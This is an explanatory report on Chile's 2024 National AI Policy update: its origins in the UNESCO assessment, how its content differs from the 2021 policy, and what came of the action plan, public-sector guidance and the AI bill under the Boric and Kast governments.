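# Chile's 2024 National AI Policy Update: Content, Funding and Results

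## From the 2021 policy to the 2024 update

Chile's National AI Policy sets out which skills and infrastructure the government wants to build, how companies and public services should adopt artificial intelligence, and which risks to guard against. President Sebastián Piñera's government approved the first version in 2021, and the government of his successor, Gabriel Boric, launched a revised version on 2 May 2024. Aisén Etcheverry led the revision as minister of science, technology, knowledge and innovation. Her ministry kept the 2021 policy's three-part structure and concentrated on the part about governance and ethics.

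The government said it updated the policy because AI had advanced so fast worldwide that opportunities and gaps had both grown within two years, according to the Diario Oficial's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025), the gazette text of the decree approving the update. Two events had also left the 2021 policy out of date. In November 2021, two months after Piñera signed it, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and ChatGPT came out a year later.

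### The 2021 policy

Work on the first policy began in 2019, when three ministries compared other countries' AI strategies and found more than 30 AI projects planned or running in Chile's public services. According to the Diario Oficial's *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), Piñera then ordered a policy and an action plan. A committee of 12 experts helped draft the text. The government counted more than 8,000 participants in the process, of whom over 5,300 had attended webinars. Only 209 people and organisations commented on the draft.

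The policy covers the ten years to 2031 and has three parts, called axes. The first, enabling factors, covers talent, infrastructure and data. The second, development and adoption, covers research and the use of AI in companies and the state. The third, on ethics, regulation and socioeconomic effects, covers topics ranging from consumer protection to gender, and the policy describes it as probably the most mixed of the three.

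A separate action plan set out the concrete measures, with 70 priority actions divided into 185 initiatives and 26 billion pesos of public investment. UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) puts this investment at about US$32 million over ten years, which is a little over US$3 million a year.

Semanario Local reported that Etcheverry attended the launch of this policy as director of the National Research and Development Agency (ANID), which distributes public research money.

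### Reopening the text in 2023

A month after becoming minister in 2023, Etcheverry called the 2021 experts back together and added some new ones. The ministry's release, carried by Mediabanco, lists ChatGPT among the reasons for revisiting the policy. Etcheverry said the focus had moved in under three years from developing the technology to its social implications. The experts discussed automation and jobs, cybersecurity, and whether Chile should legislate through general principles or narrower laws, but they reached no position on the last question. Etcheverry wanted to be clear about what Chile was trying to regulate before choosing among the European, American and Chinese models.

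The ministry did not start by redrafting. It first invited UNESCO to assess the country.

### The UNESCO assessment

UNESCO designed its Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) to help governments assess how prepared they are to apply the 2021 Recommendation. It starts with a diagnosis based on a long questionnaire about law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure, followed by consultations with people from government, business, universities and civil society. The assessors then use both to write policy recommendations.

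In Chile, the firm Foresight Consultancy did the diagnosis and drafted the report, while the Ministry of Science coordinated the workshops and helped collect the information. That makes the RAM closer to a guided self-assessment than to an outside audit. The process ran from June to September 2023. More than 200 people took part in six regions and more than 100 experts joined online, in sessions on work, democracy, government, regulation, the environment, and health, education and security. The sessions were small, with 37 people at the one on democracy in Valparaíso and 35 at the one on the environment in Magallanes. The government later slightly overstated the participation, referring in the decree to stakeholders from all the country's regions and stating in the launch publicity that all 300 participants attended in person.

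The diagnosis found that Chile had good connectivity but weak rules. Mobile networks of at least 3G reached 98% of the population, and fixed broadband was fast by world standards, though only about 10% of rural households had high-speed fixed access, compared with almost 70% of urban ones. Chile lagged in computing power and data centres. Its spending on research and development was 0.34% of GDP in 2020, among the lowest in the OECD.

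Chile's data protection law dated from 1999. Legislators had since proposed sixty amendments and passed four. No single authority enforced the law. No law required anyone to tell people they were dealing with an AI system, and none set out how to get redress for harm caused by such a system. UNESCO also repeatedly reports that nobody had evaluated whether a given Chilean programme worked. One exception was a programme that gave pupils laptops, which the budget office evaluated and found no evidence that it improved their results or attendance.

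Experts consulted by the assessors also identified obstacles that no policy text could remove by itself: money was short, ministries struggled to agree on shared priorities, and the four-year presidential term made long-term policy hard to carry through.

UNESCO made twenty recommendations, each with a deadline and a responsible body. The main ones fared as follows.

- Pass the pending laws on data protection and cybersecurity. Done. The cybersecurity law appeared in the gazette on 8 April 2024, as a later notice in the Diario Oficial (2025) records. The data protection law followed as Law 21.719, and the Diario Oficial's *Crea Comisión Asesora Ministerial para la Implementación de la Ley N° 21.719* (2025) set up a commission to prepare for it.
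- Create a specialised body for AI governance and open the debate on an AI law. Begun: the government sent Congress an AI bill in May 2024.
- Update the policy and its action plan. Done, though the ministry had meant to publish by the end of 2023.
- Use guidelines where legislation would take too long. Done within two months, through a circular on AI tools that went to all state services, reported in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Gobierno publica circular que fomenta uso responsable de herramientas de inteligencia artificial* (2023).
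- Write ethical principles into public purchasing. Partly done. The update adopts this as an aim, and the Ministerio de Hacienda, the finance ministry, describes tools from Adolfo Ibáñez University that help public bodies and their suppliers to build AI to ethical standards.
- Set up sandboxes, supervised spaces where companies can test AI under relaxed rules. Not taken up in the update's objectives on regulation or on AI in the state, although its glossary defines the word.
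- Help municipalities to write their own AI strategies. The same objectives leave this out too.
- Teach AI in schools and train officials in its ethical use. Promised at the launch, with a school curriculum that would cover AI from preschool, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026, ministra de Ciencia presenta* (2024).
- Collect better statistics on the use of AI. Adopted as an aim. The update concedes that few reliable figures on adoption exist.
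- Attract investment in computing infrastructure and study its environmental cost. Both became objectives or themes of the update.
- Plan retraining for workers whose jobs AI affects. Also adopted as an aim.
- Set up early checks on whether the policy is working. The ministry promised to report progress every six months.

The RAM contributed least to the clearest results. Congress was already well advanced on the data protection and cybersecurity bills when UNESCO asked for urgency, and the ministry had decided to revise the policy before the assessment began. UNESCO's influence is clearer in the update's content, since it specifically asked for a revision of the third axis. UNESCO also gave checks on implementation its lowest priority rating, which is odd given that the diagnosis repeatedly found programmes without evaluations.

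### A regional claim

In October 2023, the month the RAM report came out, Chile hosted a ministerial summit with UNESCO and the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean (CAF). Twenty countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Cuba and Argentina, signed the Santiago Declaration to promote ethical AI in the region. Etcheverry led the negotiations, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023). The declaration gave the signatories a forum, and the government hoped it would also give them a common voice in debates that richer countries had dominated.

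It also supported a claim repeated throughout the official texts, that Chile leads Latin America in AI. The evidence is the 2023 Latin American AI Index, which ranked Chile first. The index comes from the National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA), a research centre that works closely with the government. The Diario Oficial text lists the founding of CENIA among the steps that followed the 2021 policy, then credits those steps with Chile's first place in CENIA's own index. The ranking may still be right. Chile has strong connectivity and research by regional standards, and the index also reports that Chile makes little use of its data, files few patents and has no high-performance computing of its own for AI. But a single year's ranking can't show that the policy produced the lead. The 2020 Government AI Readiness Index, a foreign index with a different purpose from the consultancy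 Oxford Insights, ranked Chile second in the region, behind Uruguay.

### The consultation and the launch

In January 2024 the ministry put a draft of the new third axis online for comment. Digital Policy Alert's *Closed Public Consultation on National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2024* (2024) gives the dates as 15 January to 15 March. The form asked people how far they agreed with the proposed actions, and 640 took part. Depending on the item, between 78.3% and 91.7% agreed or strongly agreed. The ministry reported special support for five new themes, including children and the environment.

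The people who cared enough about AI policy to fill in a government form mostly liked the proposals, and no item met with broad rejection. Their answers don't measure public opinion, because the respondents chose to take part. It is also hard to disagree with aims like protecting children or preserving heritage when the form doesn't mention what they would cost. The ministry would have learned more by asking which aims should get money first.

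The 2024 consultation's larger limit was its scope, because it left out the first two axes, which cover talent, computing infrastructure, data, research and business adoption. The 2021 consultation had covered the whole policy, with a third as many respondents. The ministry quoted the high approval figures from 2024 when it launched the entire policy, but they apply to only one axis. The government also drew on the expert committee and on a Senate working group's report about legislating on AI.

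The launch took place at La Moneda, the presidential palace, with UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, in attendance. Etcheverry presented the update together with an action plan of 177 measures and the AI bill. Marca Chile's *With more than 100 actions committed to by 2026, Minister of Science* (2024), a reprint of the ministry's account, quotes her as saying, "Chile decides to be a protagonist." Azoulay praised Chile for turning the assessment into concrete actions, and UNESCO (2024) called it the first country to complete the RAM. UNESCO had an interest in presenting Chile as an example because other governments were just starting to use its method.

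### What the decree does

The government issued the update as a supreme decree, an order that the president and a minister sign without a vote in Congress. Decree 12 is dated 11 April 2024, three weeks before the launch. It approves the new text, repeals Decree 20 of 2021, which had approved the old one, and keeps the policy's horizon at 2031.

Decree 12 appeared in the gazette only on 28 January 2025, so the 2021 policy remained formally in force for almost nine months after the ceremony at La Moneda. The decree gives no reason for the delay. The Comptroller General's office had to check that it was lawful before publication, which may explain part of the wait. But the 2021 decree went through the same check and was published 74 days after signature, compared with 292 days for Decree 12. Nobody seems to have updated the text in the meantime either. The published version still says that the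 government will draw up the action plan "in the future", although Etcheverry had presented it months earlier.

The delay probably mattered little, because a decree of this kind has little binding force. It commits the executive to a direction and gives the Ministry of Science a mandate to coordinate the other ministries. Its objectives start with verbs such as "promote", "encourage" and "strengthen". It creates no duties for companies, no penalties and no rights that citizens could enforce in court, all of which would need a law, and it sets aside no money. The measures, with their deadlines and responsible ministries, are in the action plan rather than the decree, although UNESCO had advised the government to secure them through decrees or national budget lines.

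The policy is intended to run until 2031, but any later president can replace it by signing a new one, as Boric did with Piñera's, or leave it in force and stop funding it. Boric's term ended in March 2026, with five years of the policy left.

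## What the updated policy says and how it differs from 2021

The 2024 update fills 18 pages in the Diario Oficial, compared with 36 for the 2021 policy. It is shorter, despite covering more themes, because it usually gives each measure a single line and leaves the detail to the action plan. The 2021 policy described what the government meant to do under each measure in a paragraph or more.

The 2021 policy has 28 objectives and 70 measures, and the update has 33 objectives and 86 measures. The first two axes, on enabling factors and on development and adoption, together contain 47 measures in both versions. The entire increase in measures is in the third axis, on governance and ethics, which went from 23 to 39.

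### Objective and principles

In 2021 Piñera's government wanted to place Chile at the global forefront of AI, through research and innovation that would build new capabilities in companies, universities and the state. Boric's government instead set out to promote the ethical and responsible development and use of AI to support a new model of growth. It also dropped the 2021 objective of making Chile the southern hemisphere's hub for AI infrastructure, and now mentions only a regional one. But in her foreword to the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (May 2024), Etcheverry still promises to put Chile in the vanguard.

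The 2021 policy had four principles: human wellbeing and rights, sustainable development, inclusion, and attention to a global and changing technology. The update has three. It keeps sustainable development, makes inclusion part of the first principle, ethical and people-centred use, and turns the fourth into cooperation with other countries and between the state, companies, universities and civil society. The 2021 text in the Diario Oficial named indigenous peoples among the groups that AI must not leave behind, and included a commitment to separate strategies for Chile's regions. The update does neither, although it says AI development should take account of each territory's needs.

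The seven guidelines under the first principle are new:

- AI serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and stays under adequate human control and supervision.
- Developers and users keep foreseen and unforeseen harm to a minimum, and systems withstand outsiders' attempts to alter them for illegal ends.
- Systems comply with existing privacy law and process only data that meet legal standards of quality and integrity.
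- People know when they are dealing with an AI system, and learn how it reached its results and what its limits are.
- Development involves diverse groups, promotes equal access and avoids the biases that the law prohibits.
- Development and use are sustainable. (The guideline is no longer than that.)
- Everyone who works on a system during its life takes professional responsibility for its effects.

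Most of the seven principles are worded as rules, saying that systems "will" be developed in a certain way. But the sentence that introduces them commits the government only to promoting them, and the ministry doesn't define how much human supervision is adequate. The seven headings also match, in the same order, the requirements for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert group published in 2019, though the ministry doesn't credit that list. This is a little awkward, because the ministry complains a few pages later that the debate over AI principles has taken place mainly in the Global North. But borrowing the list has practical advantages, since companies that sell to Europe already know it.

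### Which themes changed

The update has 15 sub-axes, ten of them in the third axis.

| 2021 policy | 2024 update | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Talent; infrastructure; data | The same three | Kept |
| Development and adoption, undivided | Research, development and innovation; adoption | Split in two |
| Ethics | Regulation and institutions | Renamed |
| One measure under ethics | International coordination | Added |
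| One objective in the second axis | Environment and climate crisis | Added in the third axis |
| Part of a principle; one objective under gender | Inclusion and non-discrimination | Added, merging the two |
| Part of a principle | Children and adolescents | Added |
| One measure under intellectual property | Culture and heritage | Added |
| Effects on work | Effects on work | Kept |
| Gender | Gender equality | Renamed |
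| Creation, intellectual and industrial property | Creation and intellectual property | Renamed |
| Cybersecurity and cyberdefence | Safe digital ecosystem | Renamed and widened |
| Consumer relations | None | Dropped |

Consumer relations is the only theme the update drops entirely. In 2021 the government wanted online sellers to tell customers when they used AI, to explain automated decisions such as refusing a contract, and not to vary prices by gender or religion. The transparency guideline covers some of this, but no measure in the update deals with consumers, and the ministry doesn't explain why it dropped the theme.

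Magliona, Reyes and Lisoni (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide for lawyers, put the new title "Regulation and Institutionality" first among the main changes. They take it to emphasise the need for a regulatory framework, and the policy's objectives support this reading. In 2021 the government wanted regulatory certainty and an ecosystem that was "not over-regulated", but by 2024 it wanted a comprehensive regulatory framework. In a law firm's client alert, *Actualización de la Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, Guerrero attributes the earlier caution to uncertainty about how people would use AI.

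The six measures in the renamed sub-axis address the second half of its new title less than the first. In 2021 the government planned an agile institution that would set requirements for AI, advise the existing regulators and explore sandboxes. None of the six measures creates or describes such a body, and the government left that question to the AI bill.

### The five sub-axes presented as new

The ministry's edition labels five sub-axes as new. The 2021 policy also covered all five themes, but less prominently, so "new" often means that a theme now has its own heading.

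The sub-axis on international coordination grew from one measure to four. The ministry wants to work with other Latin American countries on the ethical governance of AI and to seek alliances with leading AI countries. It also wants Chile to take part in debates on certification and technical standards. These are sensible aims for a small country with little power to set standards alone, but the sub-axis doesn't specify a forum for Chile to join or a position for it to defend.

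In the sub-axis on the environment, the ministry wants AI tools that monitor the environment, a measure it took almost word for word from the 2021 policy, and research funding for climate applications. It also wants to assess the environmental impact of AI infrastructure and promote renewable energy in new projects. The update omits the 2021 government's promise to review the laws on the environment and energy efficiency with AI systems in mind. It discusses the energy that data centres consume but not the water that many of them need for cooling.

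Under inclusion, the ministry promises to promote the participation of under-represented groups in AI research and the use of tools that test systems for bias throughout their lives. In 2021 the government planned to set requirements for such tests, stricter for more critical systems, but only for gender discrimination. The update extends testing to bias against any group, but encourages it instead of setting requirements.

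The updated policy has two measures for children and adolescents. One would advance recommendations and rules for AI systems that involve children, to protect their data and physical and mental wellbeing. The other would encourage AI literacy from an early age. The introduction to this sub-axis also states that children's active participation in making AI policy is essential, but neither measure provides for it.

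Culture and heritage has one objective and one measure, which is to promote open databases and research projects that use AI to preserve Chile's heritage. The introduction gives examples of what this could mean, such as recording oral traditions at risk of disappearing.

### Work, gender, intellectual property and security

The ministry also marks all three objectives on work as new, although the 2021 policy already covered forecasting changes in the labour market, retraining and a review of labour law. The update mainly adds digital tools that suggest career paths to workers based on their skills, and company codes of ethics. It drops a promise to support families during retraining. It also replaces the 2021 estimates for Chile with a World Economic Forum forecast that 42% of business tasks will be automated by 2027, which the ministry states as fact.

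The ministry still wants more women in AI research and industry, and better statistics on their participation in both. In 2021 the government explained that promoting women's access meant affirmative action, such as quotas or tie-break rules. The update keeps the measure but omits this explanation.

The updated policy's intellectual property sub-axis covers whether machines can hold rights and whether the law should protect works that machines make, but not whether developers may train models on other people's works. The 2021 policy discussed the legal protection of training data and called it a question of the first order. The ministry cut that discussion while writers, artists and publishers were suing AI companies over the use of their works as training data.

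The security sub-axis keeps most of the 2021 measures on cyberattacks and extends training to critical infrastructure. Its main addition is an objective on disinformation, digital violence and their effects on mental health.

### Generative AI and the most capable models

The rise of generative AI was one of the main reasons for revising the policy, yet the updated version uses the term only three times. The introduction lists it among the factors that have sped up AI adoption. The economic case hasn't changed, as both versions cite the same 2018 Inter-American Development Bank estimate that AI could add one percentage point to Chile's growth for every three by 2035.

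The other two mentions of generative AI matter more. In the regulation sub-axis, the ministry argues that generative AI has raised social and ethical problems that need "novel and different" regulation. In the culture sub-axis, it gives the spread of generative AI as the reason for including that sub-axis.

Generative AI makes convincing fake images and voices cheap to produce, but the objective on disinformation and digital violence doesn't mention it. The ministry proposes research funding, with special attention to children and women, and education in responsible use. It doesn't propose labels for AI-generated content or duties for the platforms that spread it. The sub-axes on talent and work don't mention generative AI either, although students and office workers were among its first heavy users.

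The updated policy also defines AI inconsistently. The introduction uses the newer definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Chile. It covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, for explicit or implicit objectives. The glossary still has the older definition from the 2021 policy, which leaves out content and covers only objectives that humans have defined. A program that writes essays therefore fits the first definition better than the second. This does little harm in a policy that creates no legal duties, but the same mistake in a law could matter a great deal.

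The update contains nothing specific on risks from the most capable models. It has no measures on testing models for dangerous abilities, on their use in biological or large-scale cyber attacks, or on the loss of human control. The most closely related provisions are the guidelines on human supervision and robustness, and the security sub-axis adds that AI creates new opportunities for attackers. The ministry removed two remarks that were in the 2021 policy, a mention of possible military uses of automated systems and a warning that flaws in AI systems could lead to wrong actions.

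Chile doesn't build the most advanced AI models, so a national programme to test them may not have been the best use of a small budget. But in November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned that these models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The update describes the Santiago Declaration of the previous month at some length but doesn't mention Bletchley, though it could have done so under international coordination at no expense.

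### Criticism and the government's case

Some of the published criticism is about the 2021 policy or AI legislation in general, and applies to the update indirectly. Labbé Figueroa (2023), in the law journal article *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, describes the first policy and warns that AI threatens human freedom, in particular the freedom to think for oneself. The update touches on this in its guideline on personal autonomy and its objective on disinformation, but doesn't treat freedom of thought as a separate subject.

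Faro UDD (2025), from the Universidad del Desarrollo, questions the international race to regulate AI. It reports that countries passed 28 AI-related laws in 2023, and that one analysis classed only two of them as highly relevant. It also links the Chilean debate to a fear of falling behind Europe. The count is weak evidence either way, because other countries may have been wise to wait or simply slow. Faro UDD's objection still applies to the update, because the ministry moved from avoiding over-regulation to seeking a comprehensive framework.

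The government says the need for new regulation had become clear. In the message that accompanied the AI bill, it presents both the update and new regulation as consequences of the UNESCO assessment (Gobierno de Chile, 2024). In the update, the ministry also bases its case on the spread of generative AI and says that good regulation requires broad participation. A sceptic would first want to know which harms existing Chilean law fails to cover, and the update doesn't identify them.

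Some of the people best placed to criticise the update had helped to shape it. According to the Ministerio de Ciencia, the expert committee had 11 members, including the directors of CENIA, ANID, the research centre FAIR and GobLab, the university laboratory behind a project on ethical algorithms. The update lists work by all four among the achievements since 2021. A small country will naturally ask its leading specialists for advice, but these directors' institutions also stood to gain from more public spending on AI.

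### Public bodies and computing

The update's commitments on public bodies are among its firmest. The ministry says the government will set guidelines for the ethical use of AI in the public sector and standards on transparency, accountability and data protection. The government will also add ethical and transparency requirements to the public purchasing system and strengthen ongoing training for officials in the ethical use of AI.

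A separate objective in the second axis is to use AI to modernise the state faster. The ministry doesn't say what should happen when speed and safeguards conflict, for example when an agency wants to buy a useful system whose supplier won't explain how it works. It also dropped a 2021 plan for a regularly updated census of AI use across the state. Without that census, it is hard to know which systems the new standards should apply to.

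The policy aims to deploy high-performance computing capacity for AI in Chile, but the two measures under this objective are more modest. The government will encourage private, public and joint investment, and promote regular forecasts of demand. The policy doesn't specify how much capacity the country needs, who should own it or which researchers and companies should have access.

### Verbs, targets and deadlines

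Of the 86 measures, 44 open with a verb that commits the government only to encouraging something (*promover*, *fomentar*, *impulsar* or *incentivar*). These verbs open 23 of the 39 measures in the third axis, compared with 21 of the 47 in the first two. The part of the policy on which the ministry worked hardest therefore also has the weakest commitments. Counting verbs is a crude test, since a government can establish guidelines that go unread or encourage an investment that produces a supercomputer. But it is much harder to show that a government failed to encourage something than that it failed to build it.

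The updated policy sets no budget or deadline for any measure. It assigns only one to a ministry, in a footnote that makes the transport and telecommunications ministry responsible for the national connectivity system. The 2021 decree recorded that a committee of ministers would oversee the policy's execution, but the 2024 decree does not mention one.

The update also has fewer numerical targets. The 2021 policy set five objectives of matching or exceeding the OECD average: the number of AI experts, AI research, economic growth from AI, and the shares of women in AI research and in the AI industry. The update keeps only the targets for AI research and for women in AI research, and sets no date for either beyond the policy's general horizon of 2031. Both would be hard to check. A footnote on the research target compares what appears to be Chile's total research spending in 2020 with an OECD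 average of 2.74% of GDP, which doesn't show how far behind Chile is in AI. The target for women in AI research has no starting figure, and the ministry proposes to build the monitoring system that would supply one.

Some of this softening appears to have come late. The summary table in the ministry's edition still includes the OECD targets for economic growth and for women in industry, and a commitment to develop and implement a national strategy for anticipating changes in work. The body of the document omits both targets and replaces the commitment with an aim to study the effects of AI on work and "anticipate strategies". The gazette published the body without the table, so only the weaker wording has official status.

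In its coverage of the launch, Semanario Local described a document that would guide Chile for the next four years, but that period appears nowhere in the decree.

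## The action plan, public services and the AI bill

The decree assigns almost no tasks to particular ministries, so the government needed the action plan to carry out the 2024 update. The plan assigned 177 measures to 14 ministries, which would check progress every six months. The 2021 plan had 185 initiatives.

One hundred of the measures had a deadline of 2026. According to Marca Chile, the ministries had already committed to finishing these under Boric, which gave them 22 months. The other 77 would fall to later governments. The launch publicity, which Radio Nuevo Mundo also carried, included these examples:

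- Science: an inventory of AI infrastructure, and research funds for using AI to save energy.
- Economy: courses for small firms on specific uses of AI.
- Finance: training in ethical AI for officials at different levels.
- Labour: AI tools to promote employment.
- Social development: policies and guidelines to protect children and adolescents.
- Culture: an assessment of how AI affects the creative industries and heritage.
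- Interior: AI policies for cybersecurity.
- Health: ethical standards for publishing health databases.

Most of these actions would produce a document, a course or a fund, so it should have been easy to count how many the ministries finished.

The action plan's formal status is less clear because the decree in the Diario Oficial refers to a future action plan. The Ministry of Science treated the May 2024 plan as final, and the decree's wording is probably left over from before the launch. CCS's *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, a set of slides that Santiago's chamber of commerce published in mid-2025, still lists 177 initiatives and 14 ministries. The decree approves only the policy, so the plan depended on the ministries' own promises, and ministries broke no rule by missing its deadlines.

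### What the ministries finished

The Ministry of Science doesn't appear to have published a count of completed measures. The policy chapter of its March 2026 handover report to the incoming government, *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, gives no total of completed measures, either for all 177 or for the hundred due under Boric. It mentions a website where the ministry reports on the plan's execution. The section headed "Medidas emblemáticas implementadas" (flagship measures implemented) describes the plan's new priorities but doesn't name any measures.

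This doesn't prove that the ministries failed to deliver. But regular progress checks should have produced a total, and a government would normally want its successor to see a good total.

The finance ministry's measure in the AI plan also appears, almost word for word, in Gobierno Digital's *Plan de Acción de la Estrategia de Datos del Estado*, the action plan for the state's data strategy. It makes the ministry responsible for training different levels of the public administration in the ethical use of AI by the end of 2025. A table in the data plan marks each measure as done, begun or not started, and lists this training as not started. The ministry had also not started a guide to good practice in using data for AI or another on running AI pilots. The table is undated and seems to come from the first half of 2025, so the ministry may have run the training later.

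### Coordination between ministries

The ministry is more specific about coordination, which UNESCO's experts had named as one of the main obstacles. In 2022 its network of contacts in other ministries was small, had no formal standing and lost continuity whenever staff changed. By 2025 the network covered 18 ministries and services, which reported regularly on their measures. The ministry calls it a permanent mechanism in the handover report, but a few pages later recommends that the next government formalise it so that it survives changes of government, which suggests the network was probably not yet secure.

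A council of ministers for AI first met in 2025, at least eight months after the launch. Its job was to approve strategic guidelines and align the ministries' priorities. The ministry says the updated policy made the council possible, although the decree doesn't mention one. The ministry's chapter on the policy doesn't record any decisions by the council or a second meeting.

### Circular 711

The government's clearest result for public services, the Ministry of Science's Circular 711 with guidance on using AI tools, came before the action plan existed. The ministry lists it among the main advances in the handover report and dates it to 2024. But Guerra (2026), in *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno*, a Library of Congress study for legislators, dates it to 11 December 2023, and Radio Nuevo Mundo reported the circular that same year. The data strategy's table lists an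 unnumbered circular on ethical AI as completed, with the finance ministry responsible and a deadline at the end of 2024. That may be Circular 711 or a later document.

The ministry sent Circular 711 to 309 bodies, including Congress and the courts. It asks them to consider first whether AI is the best way to meet a public need. It also asks them to tell people which AI tools they use in services and decisions, and to let the public take part in designing systems that may affect their rights. It advises officials not to enter sensitive personal data into generative AI tools unless their institution has contracted or developed them, and to take the same care with companies' confidential information.

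Guerra classifies the circular as soft law, guidance that creates no strict legal obligations. The binding rules come from the constitution and general laws on administration, access to information and personal data. An official who puts a citizen's medical record into a public chatbot may well break the data protection law, but the circular provides no penalty.

Two other institutions have since issued guidance. In August 2024 the Council for Transparency, which oversees access to public information, published recommendations on automated decisions. They cover any computer system that supports or replaces an official's decision, including simple systems that follow fixed steps. The council recommends that public bodies publish information about these systems without waiting for a request when the systems affect fundamental rights, for example in awarding subsidies or allocating school places.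 In October 2025 the Supreme Court approved a code of ethics that limits AI to a supporting role in judges' work. Judges must check the AI's answers independently and record how they used it, but breaking the code has no disciplinary consequences.

Guerra's study is useful because it comes from outside the ministry, but it describes the rules without testing whether officials follow them. No comparable outside evidence shows how the 309 bodies changed their practice.

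### Public algorithms, municipalities and training

At the launch the government counted more than 100 public services that already used AI. ICARE's *Proyecto de Ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), slides that Etcheverry presented to a business association that month, gives examples from a repository kept by GobLab, the Adolfo Ibáñez University laboratory. They include a virtual assistant in the municipality of Renca, a system that manages a hospital's waiting lists, a tool that helps prosecutors detect criminal networks, and risk alerts for victims of domestic violence. The harm from an error could range from inconvenience, if Renca's assistant gives a wrong answer, to a death, if the alert system misses a violent partner.

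The ministry worked with GobLab on tools to check systems for bias, document them and assess their impact. The update dropped the state census, so the government also relies partly on a university to know which systems its agencies run. The data strategy's table marked work on algorithmic transparency as begun.

In 2024 and 2025, the ministry ran a programme for local governments called Municipios a la VanguardIA with the undersecretariat for regional development and the government's innovation laboratory. It taught local officials about the risks and responsible use of AI, and was more basic than the municipal strategies UNESCO had recommended. The ministry does not report how many municipalities took part or what they did afterwards. Some municipalities have introduced their own AI systems. The OECD's database of AI policies lists one in Maipú, launched in 2025, with two AI assistants that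 help applicants and municipal reviewers with building permits.

According to the same database, Hazlo con IA ("Do it with AI") has offered free online courses in generative AI to public employees and small firms since 2025. CENIA and a training body linked to the industry association SOFOFA created it, with support from three ministries and money from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. The courses cover much of what the action plan promised small firms, at little apparent cost to the state. But a company that sells AI tools paid for them, and they focus on getting work done faster. Such a sponsor has less obvious reason to fund the training in ethical use that the finance ministry had promised.

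### The AI bill in Congress

The government relied on the AI bill for binding rules, and sent it to Congress on 7 May 2024, five days after the launch. The bill sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from unacceptable uses, which it bans, to those with no evident risk. Under the original proposal, described in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024), a technical council would help define the levels and the future data protection agency would impose the penalties.

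The government merged the bill with a 2023 proposal from members of Congress and kept its own text as the basis. The science committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, held 41 hearings on the two proposals and approved the general idea unanimously. The government's cost estimate covered a single new post, a head of department in the undersecretariat of science, and members of the finance committee doubted that this was enough. They recommended rejecting the article on costs, the only one they had to examine. The government later removed that article, citing austerity.

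The committee's doubts were reasonable. Checking high-risk systems in health, employment and policing takes specialists, and the bill gave the data protection agency this work without extra money. The government could argue that the agency would exist anyway under a different law, but the new work would still add to its costs. The policy also assigned work without extra money to fund it.

The full Chamber approved the bill in general by 63 votes to 47, with 6 abstentions. The handover report dates this vote to May 2025 in the text and 4 August 2025 in a footnote. August must be right, because the CCS slides from mid-2025 list the committee's approval in May and show the floor vote as still to come. The science committee then worked through more than 100 amendments and finished on 6 October. In the final votes, the Chamber rejected some provisions and sent an incomplete bill to the Senate.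 The ministry based its advice to the next government on the committee's version rather than the version the Chamber passed. When Boric left office, the Senate committee hadn't begun discussing the bill.

### Kast's government and the policy

José Antonio Kast succeeded Boric in March 2026 and appointed Ximena Lincolao as science minister. His government doesn't appear to have repealed the 2024 update. Guerra still described Decree 12 as the basis of national AI policy in April, and nothing published since suggests that another decree has replaced it. The action plan is in a weaker position. Boric's ministry had recommended a new version for 2026–2028, with better measures of progress, but Kast's government has not announced that version or a formal end to the old one. The deadline for the hundred measures due under Boric has passed without a public account of their results.

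In August 2026, Lincolao's ministry announced its own six priorities for the period to 2030 and said it was preparing a new AI bill (Arriaza, 2026, *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030*). Lincolao said she wanted Chile to create with AI as well as consume it. Boric's ministry had a similar aim, and gave technological sovereignty as a main reason for its policy. The two governments disagree much more about regulation.

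At the end of August, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that the government would replace the entire text of the bill. Lincolao called Boric's version "incongruente" (incoherent) and objected to its European model, which focuses on preventing risks and banning uses. She preferred the approach of the United States and Singapore, which she saw as encouraging investment and innovation. Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) reported that the new text would have no risk categories. Lincolao argued that Chile should allow development, testing and experimentation at every level rather than watch as a passenger.

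In the interview *Ximena Lincolao* (Gómez, 2026), the minister called the choice between innovation and safety a false dilemma. She accepted that AI would increase unemployment, said training was the answer, and wanted a public debate without fear, "because fear paralyses". Boric's ministry had also denied that there was a conflict, arguing in the handover report that protecting fundamental rights makes innovation possible because clear rules reassure serious investors. Both governments start from the premise that innovation and safety are compatible but reach nearly opposite bills, which suggests that the premise gives little guidance on what a bill should contain. The important questions are which uses of AI could do serious harm in Chile and whether existing law can deal with them.

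Experts warned in September that the difficulty would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected, according to Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* (2026). Cooperativa's *“Pasada de máquina” de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported that the president's advisers, the finance ministry and the ministry that handles relations with Congress also had technical, legal and fiscal objections. One objection concerned a tax break that would have let technology firms deduct the full cost of their investments at once, reducing tax revenue.

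The Senate's science committee waited for the replacement, but it did not arrive in time. In November the committee unanimously approved Boric's bill in principle and set a preliminary deadline of 4 December for amendments. The version before the senators would ban social scoring, harmful manipulation and, with narrow exceptions, real-time biometric identification in public places. The highest fine would be 20,000 monthly tax units, or about US$1.4 million, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026).

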